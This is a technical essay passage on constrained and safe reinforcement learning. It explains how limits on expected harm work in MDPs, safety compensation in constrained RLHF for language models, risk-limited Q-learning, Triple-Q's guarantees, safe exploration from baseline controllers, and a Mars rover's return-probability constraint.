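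The usual reply is that the limit was meant to apply over many runs. An operator with 1,000 trips can send the robot along the short route on every fourth trip, without randomising, and expect 12.5 collisions on the short route and 7.5 on the long one, for a total of 20, or 2%. The actual number would still exceed 20 in about 44% of such batches, so even over many runs the limit holds only in expectation.

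Calvo-Fullana and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, using a controller that keeps updating the multiplier while it operates. In the route example, it would raise λ after a period with too many collisions and lower it after a period with few. It would take the short route while λ is below 150 and the long route while λ is above 150. The multiplier would hover around 150, and about a quarter of trips would take the short route. Under their assumptions, which include a version of Slater's condition, the long-run average over a single sequence of trips meets the limit with probability 1. The objective comes within a margin of the optimum, and smaller updates make that margin smaller. The controller has to keep updating because, if it stopped, it would take the same route from then on.

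This answers the objection for harms that are small, frequent and recoverable, such as scratched parcels. It doesn't help someone the robot injures on its third trip, since the guarantee holds only over an unlimited future. If the operator thinks nobody should face a risk above 2%, the limit has to apply to each route separately. The robot must then always take the long route, which adds 1.5 minutes per run.

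### Harm averaged over prompts

The expectation in a constrained MDP also averages over starting states. Suppose that half of all runs now start beyond the fork, where no collision is possible. A 2% limit over all runs then allows a 4% collision probability in runs that reach the fork, so the robot may take the short route three quarters of the time instead of one quarter, even though neither route has become safer.

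Language models trained under a limit on expected harm have the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues used a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, and trained the language model to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. The prompt acts as the starting state and the response as the action.

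The cost can be negative. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from comparisons of responses and from labels that mark each one as safe or unsafe. Training on the labels pushes the scores of safe responses below zero and those of unsafe responses above it.

Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), so the cost gets half of the total weight at λ = 1 and 80% at λ = 4. Dai and colleagues estimate the expected cost from a moving average of the cost model's scores. One multiplier therefore covers all prompts, and a low average cost on harmless prompts reduces the pressure to improve the answers to dangerous ones.

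*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this pitfall "safety compensation". Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and the limit on the average cost is 0. If 900 safe responses have a cost of −1 each and 100 unsafe ones have a cost of 8 each, the average is (−900 + 800)/1,000 = −0.1. The model meets the limit, although a tenth of its responses are unsafe. Adding more harmless prompts to the training set would lower the average further without changing any of the unsafe responses. The average is also a poor estimate of the cost of responses to a user who sends only dangerous prompts.

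A limit on the cost of every response would stop safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that such a problem is hard to solve with neural networks because the limit applies to every possible response. Earlier work therefore relaxed it to a limit on the expected cost. Several later methods keep an expected-cost limit and change how training enforces it. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Constrained direct preference optimisation and its primal-dual successor learn more directly from the preference data. These methods may need less memory and computation, but they still limit only the average cost, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones.

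Rectified Policy Optimization, the remedy proposed in the paper that named safety compensation, rectifies costs by replacing negative values with zero, so that especially safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. In the example, the 900 safe responses then count as 0 and the average rises from −0.1 to 0.8, well above the limit. The average rectified cost can be zero only if the probability of an unsafe response is zero. The paper assumes that every prompt has some response with a cost of exactly 0, which is plausible if the model can refuse to answer. However, a rectified cost can't be negative, so no policy can have an average below a limit of zero, and Slater's condition fails. A multiplier that responds to the average rectified cost can then never fall, which may eventually make the model too cautious.

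Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with the Seldonian framework, a method for designing algorithms that satisfy a constraint with a stated probability. The average cost in the test sample must be below the limit by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. For costs between −1 and 1 and 10,000 independent test prompts, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires a sample average of about −0.025 or less to conclude with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 0. Given enough data, the model with 100 unsafe responses in 1,000 could pass such a test, because its true average cost is below the limit.

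*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes leaving a language model's weights unchanged and adjusting the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. It also describes RAD, another 2026 method, which replaces the limit on mean cost with a condition called dominance that applies to the whole distribution of costs. In its simplest form, dominance requires that for every level of cost, the new model exceeds that level no more often than a reference model does. If the reference model gave unsafe responses to 5% of prompts, a model that did so for 10% would fail, however harmless its other responses were. If the comparison pools all prompts, a new model could still pass while causing more harm on some kinds of prompts and less on others.

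*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. No fixed penalty per collision produced the right policy in the route example, but a fixed penalty on only the excess over the limit can. Suppose the robot's operator minimises the average time plus 200 minutes × (collision probability − 0.02) whenever the probability is above 0.02, and the average time alone otherwise. Until the robot takes the short route 25% of the time, taking it more often saves time without adding a penalty. Beyond that, each extra percentage point saves 0.06 minutes but adds a penalty of 0.08 minutes, so the minimum is at exactly 25%. Replacing the 200 with any number above 150 gives the same result. Because the penalty depends on the policy's overall collision probability, the operator can't compute it one collision at a time, and the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP with a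 single cost per step. For a language model, this kind of penalty prevents compensation only if the excess is measured separately for each prompt.

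## Learning a risk-limited policy with Q-learning

The linear program for a constrained MDP requires the transition probabilities. Engineers who don't have them can learn a policy from samples instead, provided the learner estimates the risk as well as the ordinary objective. In 2001 Geibel used a variant of Q-learning to find policies with the lowest possible risk. Geibel and Wysotzki extended this in 2005 to the more useful problem of maximising the expected return (the sum of rewards in a run) while keeping the probability of ever entering an error state at or below a limit ω.

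### Two tables and a weight

The learner keeps two tables. Q(x, u) estimates the return from taking action u in state x, and R(x, u) estimates the risk. Suppose the action leads to state x′, with reward r and a risk signal e, which is 1 when a run leaves an error state and 0 otherwise. The learner then corrects both entries:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [r + γ Q(x′, u*) − Q(x, u)]

R(x, u) ← R(x, u) + α [e + R(x′, u*) − R(x, u)].

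Both updates use the same next action u*, the one with the highest combined score ξQ(x′, u) − R(x′, u). If each table used its own best action, Q would estimate the return of a policy that maximizes return and R would estimate the risk of a policy that minimizes risk, so no single policy would have both.

The weight ξ starts at 0, so at first only the risk counts and the learner approaches the minimum-risk policy. If even this policy exceeds ω, the problem has no solution. Otherwise the learner raises ξ slightly, continues learning from the existing tables until the policy settles, and repeats. When the risk exceeds ω, it stops and keeps an earlier policy. If return and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so the method amounts to starting with an infinite penalty and lowering it in steps until the policy becomes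 too risky.

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this on a six-by-six grid with 11 error squares along two edges and two goals, one of them next to the error squares. Each move had a 0.21 probability of not going as intended, and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy with the highest average return, 0.460, exceeded the limit when starting from two of the squares. The minimum-risk policy had an average return of 0.442 and met the limit from every non-error square. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that also met the limit. This was an easy test, because even the minimum-risk policy's average return was only 4% below the highest.

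### The feed tank

The main experiment used a control problem that Li and colleagues published in 2002. A tank feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances and works best at a steady flow. At each of 16 steps, the controller sets the outflow to one of 21 values between 0.55 and 1.05. The penalty at each step is the squared difference between the outflow and its ideal value, 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and changes by 0.1 × (inflow − outflow) at each step. It must stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

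The inflow averages 1.8 in the first two steps, falls to 0.2 by the ninth and recovers to 1.2 at the end. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between inflows is 0.95 for neighbouring steps and drops by 0.05 for each further step between them, so a run that starts with above-average inflow usually stays above average. With average inflows and a constant outflow of 0.8, the level peaks at 0.74 after four steps. Random variation would put about 30% of runs above 0.75 at that point, so the controller has to depart from the ideal outflow to meet a strict limit.

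Li and colleagues knew the equations and the inflow distribution and calculated 16 outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that also fixed its outflows in advance and another that observed the level before each decision. They repeated the training ten times and tested each policy on 1,000 simulated runs. The table gives the sum of squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

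| Controller | Observes the level | Risk limit of 20% | Risk limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, known model | No | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned | No | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned | Yes | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller that observed the level beat the model-based plan by 38% at the looser limit and 59% at the stricter one, but it also had more information. When both controllers fixed their outflows in advance, the learned one did 15% better at the looser limit and 29% worse at the stricter one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of observing the level than for the value of learning. A fairer comparison would have used a model-based controller that recalculated its plan after every step, which Geibel and Wysotzki mention but don't test.

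The safest learned policies that observed the level never left the permitted range in their test runs. However, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that a given policy's failure probability is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Learning has a clearer advantage over the method of Li and colleagues when that method's assumptions of linear dynamics and a normal distribution fail. They failed in a second version of the task, where the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within limits and the inflow concentrations followed one of two patterns, chosen at random at the start of each run. The learning algorithm needed no change, but the lowest risk it reached was 6.2%, so a user with a 5% limit would have had no acceptable policy. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that adding inflow rates or past measurements to the state would lower this risk. In the simpler task, adding the two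 previous levels improved the combined score for many weights, because past levels help to predict correlated inflows.

### What the heuristic can miss

Geibel and Wysotzki call their algorithm heuristic. They consider only deterministic policies, partly because these are more predictable, although the best policy under a risk limit may have to randomise. With the delivery robot's two routes, the algorithm would choose the long one until ξ reached 1/150 and then switch to the short one, which breaks the limit. However small the steps in ξ, it would then have to go back to the long route, which takes 1.5 minutes more than the best randomised policy does on average.

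The algorithm can also miss the best deterministic policy. Each value of ξ corresponds to a penalty, and no penalty selects the 9-minute third route, so the algorithm can't find it. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest that using a different weight for each state might lead to better policies.

For a fixed weight, the tables converge if there are finitely many states, return and risk have the same discount factor, and, when that factor is 1, every policy eventually ends the run. Usually the return is discounted and the risk is not, which violates the second condition. Viewed from the start of the run, later rewards then count for less while later failures still count in full, so the best policy becomes more cautious over time. A policy that depends only on the state can't do this, and the learner may oscillate between policies.

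The feed tank's level is continuous, so Geibel and Wysotzki replaced the tables with neural networks, which have no general guarantee of convergence. The estimated risk didn't rise smoothly with ξ, so they chose the policy with the highest return among those whose estimated risk was below ω. Choosing from many noisy estimates favours policies whose risk is underestimated, so the chosen policy needs a separate test.

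### A price that adjusts during learning

Triple-Q, a 2021 algorithm by Wei and colleagues, replaces the gradual increase in ξ with a penalty on violations that rises and falls during training. It learns over K episodes, or runs, of H steps each, in a system with S states and A actions. Each step yields a reward and a utility, both between 0 and 1, and the expected total utility must be at least ρ. A limit on a cost fits this form if the utility at each step is 1 minus the cost.

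The algorithm keeps a table Q for the reward, a table C for the utility, and a number Z, the virtual queue. In each state it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(x, u) + (Z/η) C(x, u),

where η is a constant, so that Z/η acts as the Lagrange multiplier. After every block of K^0.6 episodes, the queue changes to

Z ← the larger of 0 and Z + ρ + ε − (the average estimated utility in the block).

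The queue grows by the required utility and shrinks by the utility achieved, so if a block falls short, utility gets more weight in the next block. The margin ε makes the requirement slightly stricter than the real one. With K = 100,000, a block lasts 1,000 episodes, η is 10, and the weight on utility changes 100 times. Changing it more often would leave too little time to learn the tables under each weight, and changing it less often would slow the search for the right weight.

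Triple-Q explores by adding a bonus to both tables at each update, with a larger bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried. Every entry also starts at H, the highest possible total. An untried action therefore looks highly rewarding and perfectly safe, which encourages the learner to try it. The margin ε compensates for this optimism in the final totals, but it doesn't stop the learner from trying a dangerous action.

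Wei and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy that meets the requirement. Apart from logarithmic factors, they prove that the regret is at most of order

H⁴ √(SA) K^(4/5) / δ,

where δ is the slack, the margin by which some policy exceeds the required utility. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like K^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as many episodes. Methods that estimate the transition probabilities can achieve regret of order √K, for which halving takes only four times as many.

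### A condition of 10^24 episodes

The theorem also guarantees zero violation over the whole of training if

K ≥ (16 √(S A H⁶ ι³) / δ)^5,

where ι is a logarithmic term, and if K is at least e^(1/δ). Take 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and set ι and δ to 1. The square root is about 4,472, multiplying by 16 gives about 71,550, and the fifth power is about 2 × 10^24. A simulator that ran a million episodes per second would need about 60 billion years. Setting ι to 1 is also very generous. The theorem defines it as 128 times the logarithm of √(2SAH) × K, which raises the requirement to about 10^56 episodes.

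The condition guarantees that Triple-Q eventually reaches zero violation, but it isn't necessary, so shorter training may also work. In a grid world where the robot was allowed to hit obstacles at most six times per run on average, Triple-Q learned a good policy within the limit after about 20,000 episodes, averaged over five trials.

The theorem doesn't support that result, however. In the 10-state example with ι = 1, the margin ε that the theorem requires for 20,000 episodes is about 4,900, although no policy can have a total utility above 10. The queue would therefore grow after every block, and the reward would soon have almost no effect on the learner's choices. A practical version needs a much smaller margin, which the theorem doesn't cover. The regret bound is also uninformative at this scale, because it exceeds the worst possible regret until about 7 × 10^23 episodes. For any training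 run of practical length, the case for Triple-Q therefore depends on experiments.

### Safe after training or safe during it

"Zero violation" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Wei and colleagues define violation as the sum over episodes of the required utility minus the expected utility of the policy in use, so episodes with utility to spare offset those that fall short. Suppose the limit is a collision probability of 2% and training lasts 50,000 episodes. A learner that collided in each of the first 1,000 episodes and never again would have zero violation, since 2% of 50,000 is 1,000.

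This guarantee limits the total expected harm of training, which may be enough for a fleet of cheap robots in an empty warehouse. But it doesn't protect someone standing next to the robot in the 500th episode, because that requires the policy used in that episode to meet the limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki's method aims only for a policy that is safe after training. Its learner has to enter error states during training, which did no harm in the feed-tank experiment because the tank was simulated. To be safe in every training episode, a learner needs some knowledge before the first episode, because without data it can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones. A known safe policy or an expert's demonstrations can supply this knowledge, as the next section explains.

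### Ending with a single policy

Triple-Q doesn't settle on one policy. The operator can store all K policies from training and draw one at random for each new run. The average over the draws meets the requirement, but a particular draw may be a poor policy from early in training. Alternatively, the operator can freeze the two tables and let the queue keep changing, which worked well in the grid world but has no theoretical guarantee.

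When a problem has N limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most N places. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024) use this result in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*. Their algorithm, PRI, uses short runs of Triple-Q to test which actions it can remove without losing reward or breaking a limit. The remaining actions define a few deterministic policies. PRI then estimates how often to use each one and combines them into one policy.

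Zhou and colleagues call a problem well separated if removing an action the optimal policy needs causes a loss above some fixed size. For such problems, they prove regret of order H√K, apart from logarithmic factors, and show that no algorithm can do substantially better on all of them. The result holds only when K is large enough, and how large again depends on the numbers of states and actions. When slack in one episode can't offset a violation in another, a modified version of the algorithm has a total violation of order H√K instead of zero. The average violation per episode then shrinks with longer training, but the total may keep growing.

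Over 8 million episodes of a small test problem where the optimal reward was 1.573, PRI lost an average of 0.009 of reward per episode and Triple-Q lost 0.196. Both had zero violation by the signed measure. PRI's final policy earned 1.561 and had a utility of 2.016, just above the required 2. In a grid world, its final policy had a cost of 0.499 against a limit of 0.5 and made one randomised decision. Each of that experiment's two main phases took 5 million episodes, so the method can need a lot of data even though it is model-free.

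Other research aims for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy approaches the optimum without averaging over earlier policies. This is difficult because the best policy for a fixed penalty can change abruptly as the penalty varies, as it does at 150 minutes per collision in the route example. A small bonus for randomness, of strength τ, makes this change gradual. With τ = 0.1 minutes, a fixed penalty of about 152.7 minutes per collision makes the robot take the short route in 25% of runs, the optimal share.

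*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses a smoothed method of this kind. Its proof shows that when the multipliers change, the logarithm of the best policy changes by at most a constant times the change in the multipliers divided by τ. Getting within order ε of the optimum requires τ to be of order ε, so greater accuracy can make the policy more sensitive to errors in the multipliers.

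Sample complexity, the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy, also depends on how the learner obtains them. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) assumes a simulator that can produce a transition from any chosen state and action. In a linear constrained MDP, d features of each state and action determine the transitions. The paper proves the first guarantees for such problems that are near-optimal in both d and the accuracy ε, whether the policy may violate the constraint by an amount of order ε or not at all. For problems small enough to store in tables, it matches the best earlier guarantees. Triple-Q and PRI solve a harder problem because they can only continue from the state their last action led to. The simulator-based guarantees apply to the policy after training, and any crashes during training happen in the simulator.

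### Searching a few steps ahead

The RAlph planner, which Brázdil and colleagues published in 2020, combines learning with a model. It needs transition probabilities only for the states its search reaches. From the current state, it builds a tree of possible futures and uses learned estimates of return and risk at the leaves. It then solves a linear program over the tree to find a randomised choice of action that maximises return within the risk limit.

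The planner updates the risk limit after each step. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and the chosen action causes immediate failure with probability 0.5. If the system survives, its remaining risk r must satisfy 0.5 + 0.5r ≤ 0.6, so the new limit is 0.2. If the planner applied the original limit at every step instead, the total risk could grow far beyond it.

Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph on mazes with gold and traps, using 1,000 runs for each setting. In a maze with 1,136 states and a 10% risk limit, RAlph failed in 0.1% of runs, while an older planner without learned estimates failed in 64.9%. The largest maze had about 6.5 million states, compared with at most 752 in the reported results for an earlier method with formal guarantees. After training on this maze for about 14 minutes with a 10% limit, RAlph failed in 6.2% of runs and had an average payoff of 1,311.

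RAlph gives up formal guarantees for this speed, because errors in the learned risk estimates carry over into the linear program. The search also misses good policies. Removing the risk limit can't lower the best achievable payoff, yet the average payoff in the largest maze was 1,276 without a limit, lower than with the 10% limit.

### Neural networks and a budget of 25

Robots with continuous joint angles and speeds have too many states for tables, so researchers use neural networks for both the policy and the cost estimates. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization, which changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to raise the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. In 2019 Ray and colleagues added Lagrange multipliers to two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO. Wei and colleagues also built a neural version of Triple-Q, which learned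 a safe navigation policy in about 0.45 million training steps, compared with 4.5 million for another method.

The older methods now serve mainly as baselines on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must move quickly or navigate around hazards. Its standard limit is an expected cumulative cost of 25 per run. When each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, so a policy can meet the limit even if every run includes unsafe steps.

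*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its method matches or outperforms existing baselines on nearly all the single-agent tasks. The comparison first checks that the expected cost is below 25 and then ranks the methods by return. During training, the method penalises only the part of a run's cost above a budget b. With b = 25, a run with a cost of 40 counts as 15 and a run with a cost of 10 counts as 0, so low-cost runs can't offset high-cost ones. The user may choose b at evaluation time to get the highest return with an average cost within 25. If the user chooses b and reports the score from the same runs, the reported cost will tend to be too low.

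A good result at 25 may not carry over to a different kind of limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the budget by 1 − γ to get a threshold for each step, which is 0.25 at γ = 0.99. On one of its eight tasks, CarButton, the conversion fits poorly, and a version with a fixed multiplier either exceeds the original budget or loses most of its reward. The unit of cost also varies. In *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, the cost of breaking a speed limit is the same however large the excess, while the cost of rising above a height limit grows with the height.

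Some recent tests set stricter limits. *SGPC* (2026) evaluates two versions of its method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds each, at limits of 25, 15 and 5. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares its method with ten others, including Constrained Policy Optimization, and sets the limit for those ten to 0. At that limit, safe runs can't offset unsafe ones. The policies in that comparison sample actions from a bell curve around a learned mean, so every range of actions has some probability. Wherever a badly chosen action can cause harm, such a policy can approach a limit of 0 but can't meet it exactly unless the operator switches off the randomness.

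## Exploring with an expert's demonstrations and keeping a way back

Geibel and Wysotzki's Q-learning estimates risk by counting its own failures. A learner that has to be safe from its first run can't do that, so it needs a warning sign that it can check before anything goes wrong. One sign is that the system has reached a state unlike any that an expert has shown it. Another is that it can no longer return to where it started.

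### Copying a safe controller

García and Fernández (2014) use unfamiliarity as the warning sign in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, first published in a journal in 2012. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, starts from a baseline policy, an existing controller that performs the task safely but not very well. The baseline can be a person or a hand-written program, and their experiments used a program.

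PI-SRL first copies the baseline into a case base, a list of states with the action to take in each. It measures how far apart two states are by their Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their variables. A state is known if it lies within a threshold θ of some stored case, and unknown otherwise. The risk function has only two values:

risk(x) = 0 if the nearest stored case is closer than θ, and 1 otherwise.

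García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states when the baseline runs. A known state is therefore at most about one typical step away from a stored case.

A copy made by recording everything the baseline did in 100 runs of a helicopter simulation kept crashing, even with 600,000 cases. The copy's actions differed slightly from the baseline's, and these differences added up until the helicopter drifted to states far from any case, where the nearest case's action was wrong. PI-SRL instead lets the unfinished copy take control. The copy uses the nearest case's action when the state is known. Otherwise, the baseline acts, and the algorithm stores the state and action as a new case, so cases accumulate in the states the copy reaches. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the copy flew without crashing, though its average score was 9% worse than the baseline's.

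### Adding noise to the copy

To improve on the baseline, the learner has to try new actions. In known states, PI-SRL now draws each action from a bell curve centred on the stored action, with standard deviation σ. If the system enters an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the system returns to a known one. A larger σ makes the system leave the known states more often, so García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. They suggest starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great.

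A run changes the case base only if its total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. For each known state x in such a run, the algorithm computes

r + γV(x′) − V(x),

where r is the reward, x′ the next state and V the stored value of a state. If the result is positive, the new action did better than expected and replaces the stored one. The algorithm also adds the run's unknown states as new cases and deletes the least-used cases when the list is full. This filter keeps failed runs from spoiling the policy, but it can't undo the damage they cause.

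García and Fernández tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. The values of σ differ widely between tasks because the actions have different units.

| Task | What counts as a failure | Runs | Low noise | Noise level with the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | Hitting a wall or an obstacle | 500 | No failures at σ = 0.0009, but little improvement | 78.8 failures on average at σ = 0.09 |
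| Balancing a pole on a cart | Tilting more than 12 degrees or leaving the track | 12,000 | Fewer failures and a lower reward | 243 failures at σ = 0.00009 |
| Hovering a helicopter | Crashing | 5,000 | No failures at σ = 0.0009 or below | A low number of crashes at σ = 0.009 |
| Managing a company | Going bankrupt | 100 | No failures at σ = 9 or below | A low number of bankruptcies at σ = 90 |

In the parking task, the learner found a shorter path on the other side of the obstacle. The average reward per run rose from the baseline's 4.75 to about 6.1, but the car crashed in 16% of the runs. The helicopter did better, with its average score rising from about −78,000 under the baseline to about −15,000, where 0 would be perfect. On every task, using ten times the noise in the last column caused more failures without raising the reward.

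The learner also fails more often when the known region is close to the error states. At first, some of the stored cases for the pole were close to the point of failure, and 126 of the 243 failures came in the first 4,000 runs. As the learner replaced these cases with ones in which the pole was nearer to upright, the failure rate fell by about half.

García and Fernández also adapted Geibel and Wysotzki's method to continuous actions and started it from the same case base. The adapted method needed about 3,000 helicopter runs, with many crashes, to learn its risk estimates. In the company task, 100 runs produced too few bankruptcies for it to learn them at all. PI-SRL can compute its risk function before the first failure, because the function depends only on the stored cases. This is the main argument for using unfamiliarity as a warning sign.

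### Whether unfamiliar means dangerous

The risk function is 1 in every unknown state, even a harmless one, so it does not estimate the probability of failure. The states along the shorter parking route were unknown at first, so the learner had to enter states it classed as risky to find that route.

A state near a stored case can also be dangerous. The simulated helicopter crashes if its speed along any axis exceeds 5 metres per second, and θ for this task is 0.3. Suppose the state records speed in these units and one stored case has a speed of 4.9. An otherwise identical state with a speed of 5.1 is 0.2 away, so the algorithm counts it as known, although the helicopter has crashed. The distance between states also depends on the units used. Recording a car's position in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the differences in position by 100 and leave the differences in angle unchanged.

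García and Fernández define a safe case base so that it contains no dangerous known states. They also assume that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Neither assumption holds at a cliff edge. They acknowledge that the algorithm will often enter error states while exploring if those states begin where the known region ends, and they suggest adding a check for known states that lead directly to an error state.

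The method also depends on the baseline being safe, both when the algorithm copies it and when the baseline takes over in unknown states. In one test, García and Fernández made the car's steering three times as noisy after the copying stage and set σ to 0, so the algorithm added no noise. The car still kept hitting the wall. The baseline had been safe only in the conditions in which it was copied. In another test, they gave the helicopter worse starting policies. The algorithm still learned a near-optimal policy when the starting policy crashed occasionally, but with more crashes on the way. When the starting policy crashed in nearly every run, the algorithm crashed more and settled on a poor policy.

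Later methods replace the yes-or-no risk function. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) uses a continuously increasing function that gives the probability of ending in failure from each state, so the learner can distinguish degrees of risk. The method still assumes reasonably smooth behaviour and Euclidean distances, so its risk estimates could also be wrong near a cliff edge.

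*Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) compares a new state with states known to be risky. The learner need not treat a new state as risky if it resembles none of them, which avoids much unnecessary caution. However, the method needs some known risky states first, either from the learner's own failures or from a list someone has made.

*SPoRt* (2025) uses a maximum policy ratio to give a model-free bound on the probability that a new policy violates a safety requirement. In a simple version, suppose a baseline policy chooses actions at random and fails in 0.1% of 100-step runs. If the new policy never makes an action more than 1.02 times as likely as the baseline does, no run becomes more than 1.02^100 ≈ 7.2 times as likely, so the new policy's failure probability is at most 0.72%. Unlike σ, the ratio directly limits the probability of failure. But this simple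 version gives no useful bound for long runs, because the factor grows to about 400 million over 1,000 steps.

### The probability of getting back

A robot can also get into trouble in small, familiar-looking steps, for example by creeping down a slope it can't climb back up. Most theoretical guarantees for exploration don't cover this problem, because they depend on the assumption that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy.

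*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes that the expected travel time between any two states is at most half an episode. By Markov's inequality, the system then reaches a given state within three quarters of an episode with probability at least 1/3, so 12 attempts give it at least a 99% chance of getting there. For a crashed helicopter, the expected travel time is infinite and no number of attempts is enough.

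Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn the ability to return into a constraint. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it has beliefs about them in the form of a probability distribution over possible MDPs. It starts from a home state x(0) and follows an exploration policy until a random recall time T. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

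E[the probability of reaching x(0) from x(T) under the return policy] ≥ δ.

The expectation is over the agent's beliefs, the random events during exploration and the recall time. With δ = 0.98, an agent recalled at a random moment must have at least a 98% chance of getting home, according to its own beliefs. Like a failure probability, this expectation is risk-neutral.

Moldovan and Abbeel explain why three simpler definitions fail. The first, which labels individual states and actions as safe or unsafe, fails because in one of their examples a safe policy and an unsafe one start with the same action and visit the same state, but differ in what they do there. Safety therefore has to be a property of the whole policy.

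A weaker constraint would require only that a way back exists in each possible MDP. Suppose there is certainly a way home, but it is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and the wrong turn is fatal. The agent would meet this weaker constraint but have only a 50% chance of choosing correctly. This is why the constraint requires a single return policy for all the possibilities.

The third would average the possible MDPs into one and check whether the agent can return in that model. Suppose the way home passes through a gate that is open with probability 0.8 and permanently locked otherwise. In the averaged model, each attempt to pass succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, every attempt fails if the gate is locked, so the probability of getting home is only 0.8.

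### A constraint that a computer can check

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, like the search for a deterministic policy in a constrained MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of three-alternative clauses. They turn the puzzle into a map on which the way home passes through every clause. The agent can get through a clause only through a true alternative, and it believes all combinations of values are equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to decide whether a safe policy exists would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

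Their solution is to use the averaged model after all, but with a penalty for uncertainty. For an action u in state x, the penalty is

the sum over x′ of E[min(0, P(x′ | x, u) − p(x′ | x, u))],

where P is the unknown transition probability and p is its mean under the agent's beliefs. The penalty is zero if the agent is sure of the probabilities and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the averaged model with this penalty never overestimates the probability of getting home.

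For the gate, the penalty is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. In the averaged model, the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is −0.4 and the estimated probability of return falls from 1 to 0.6. The true value is 0.8, so the estimate is safe, but the estimated probability of failure is twice the true one. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid-world example.

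The computation then has two steps. The first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy and a lower bound on the probability of getting home from each state. The second solves a constrained MDP. It maximises a bonus for exploring, but the average of these bounds, minus a further penalty for uncertainty about the outward journey, must be at least δ. Linear programming can solve both. The solution is often a randomised policy, which sometimes made the agent wander, so Moldovan and Abbeel replaced each random choice with the safest action it included.

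### A rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using real height data for a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. A rover there has to navigate partly on its own, because instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive. The simulation divided the area into squares of 20 by 20 metres and let the rover drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The rover could therefore drive into many places that it couldn't leave by the same route.

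Each test lasted 15,000 steps. The exploration scores in the table show how far entropy, a measure of the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, fell, so higher is better.

| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

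The rover without a return requirement explored the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring a 98% chance of return in the averaged model, without the penalty, worked just as badly. The rover could not achieve a return probability of 1. In randomly generated grid worlds, the constraint also increased the share of squares the agent explored.

These results are good evidence that a safety constraint can help exploration when mistakes are permanent. But Moldovan and Abbeel don't report how often rovers with a 98% requirement got stuck, so the results are weaker evidence that the stated probabilities are accurate.

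The guarantee is also weaker than it looks over a long mission. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and, as printed, treats the rover's current position as home each time, so each plan may include a new 2% chance of not returning. If ten moves in a row each used the full 2%, the rover could have an 18% chance of losing the way back to where it started.

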